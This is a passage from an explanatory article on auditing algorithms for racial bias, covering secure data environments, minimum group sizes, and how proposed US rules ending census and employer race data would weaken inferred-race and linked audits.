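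A secure environment, like the data clean room in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users, limits what analysts can take out. Algorithm Audit used DUO's own platform for DUO's documents and lost access when the work ended. Such an environment can let analysts study individual records and adjust for other factors without releasing any records.

OpenAI's study set the minimum group size at 100 people, ten times the Dutch minimum. A higher minimum protects people better, but in 2019 a minimum of 100 would have hidden the figure for the roughly 80 students of Dutch or European origin whom DUO found to be misusing the grant, and the groups could not have been compared. The people who are easiest to identify in small groups often belong to the minorities an audit is meant to protect, so withholding those groups' results also makes it harder to find out how the system treats them.

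### Will there still be race data to join?

The United States may collect less race data in future. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to advance a rule that would end the reports, covering about 50 million workers, in which employers give the race and sex of their staff. On 10 September, the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census onward. Both were still proposals in November, according to *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026).

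The administration calls racial categories arbitrary and cites the Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) quotes a draft of the census rule, which aims to prevent "distortions created from the inclusion of personal questions". The paper also says that agencies dropping race questions from other surveys have cited paperwork, legal interpretations and changed priorities.

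Crude race categories can still reveal that a system fails one group more often. The categories have changed over time, as the social security files show, and some people dislike being asked about their race. But if the question were dropped, companies could still guess people's race from existing tables, and those guesses would be harder to check.

Opponents argue that the data are needed to measure differences that would exist anyway. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 520,000 white Americans and 85,000 Black Americans in 2023. The death rate is 21% higher among Black Americans, but without the size of each population, the counts make heart disease look like mainly a white problem. Paul Starr, an editor of *The American Prospect* whose commentary Grossi summarises, calls the administration inconsistent because it is also requiring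 colleges to report the race of applicants and students.

The census proposal would not remove race from the American Community Survey, a smaller survey the bureau runs every year. That would reduce the loss, though a former congressional census official told Axios that other surveys use the full census as their benchmark.

In audits, inferred race would be the first thing to become less accurate, because it relies on census counts of each neighbourhood. In the earlier example, a person called Lee lived in an area that was 50% white and 40% Black, which gave a 59% probability of being Black. If the area had since become 70% white and 20% Black, the correct probability would be 36%. An auditor still using the 2020 counts would classify Lee as Black when Lee is more likely to be white. Such errors would be most common in neighbourhoods that are changing quickly.

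Linked audits would deteriorate more slowly. Bakker and colleagues took most people's race from the 2010 census, and for adults such answers stay useful for decades. But nobody born after the 2020 census has a census answer on record. Auditors studying young borrowers in the 2040s would have to find their race elsewhere, much as auditors today must for people who got their social security numbers through hospital birth registration.

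Auditors can't link the employer reports to a usage log because the reports contain only totals, not records of individuals. They can use the totals to compare the people a hiring tool selects with the existing workforce. New York City's law on hiring tools requires bias audits to compare racial groups, and it uses the federal reporting requirement to define those groups. If that requirement disappears, the city may have to write its own definition.

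Neither proposal covers state voter rolls, so they would become more important as a source of self-reported race in the few states that record it.
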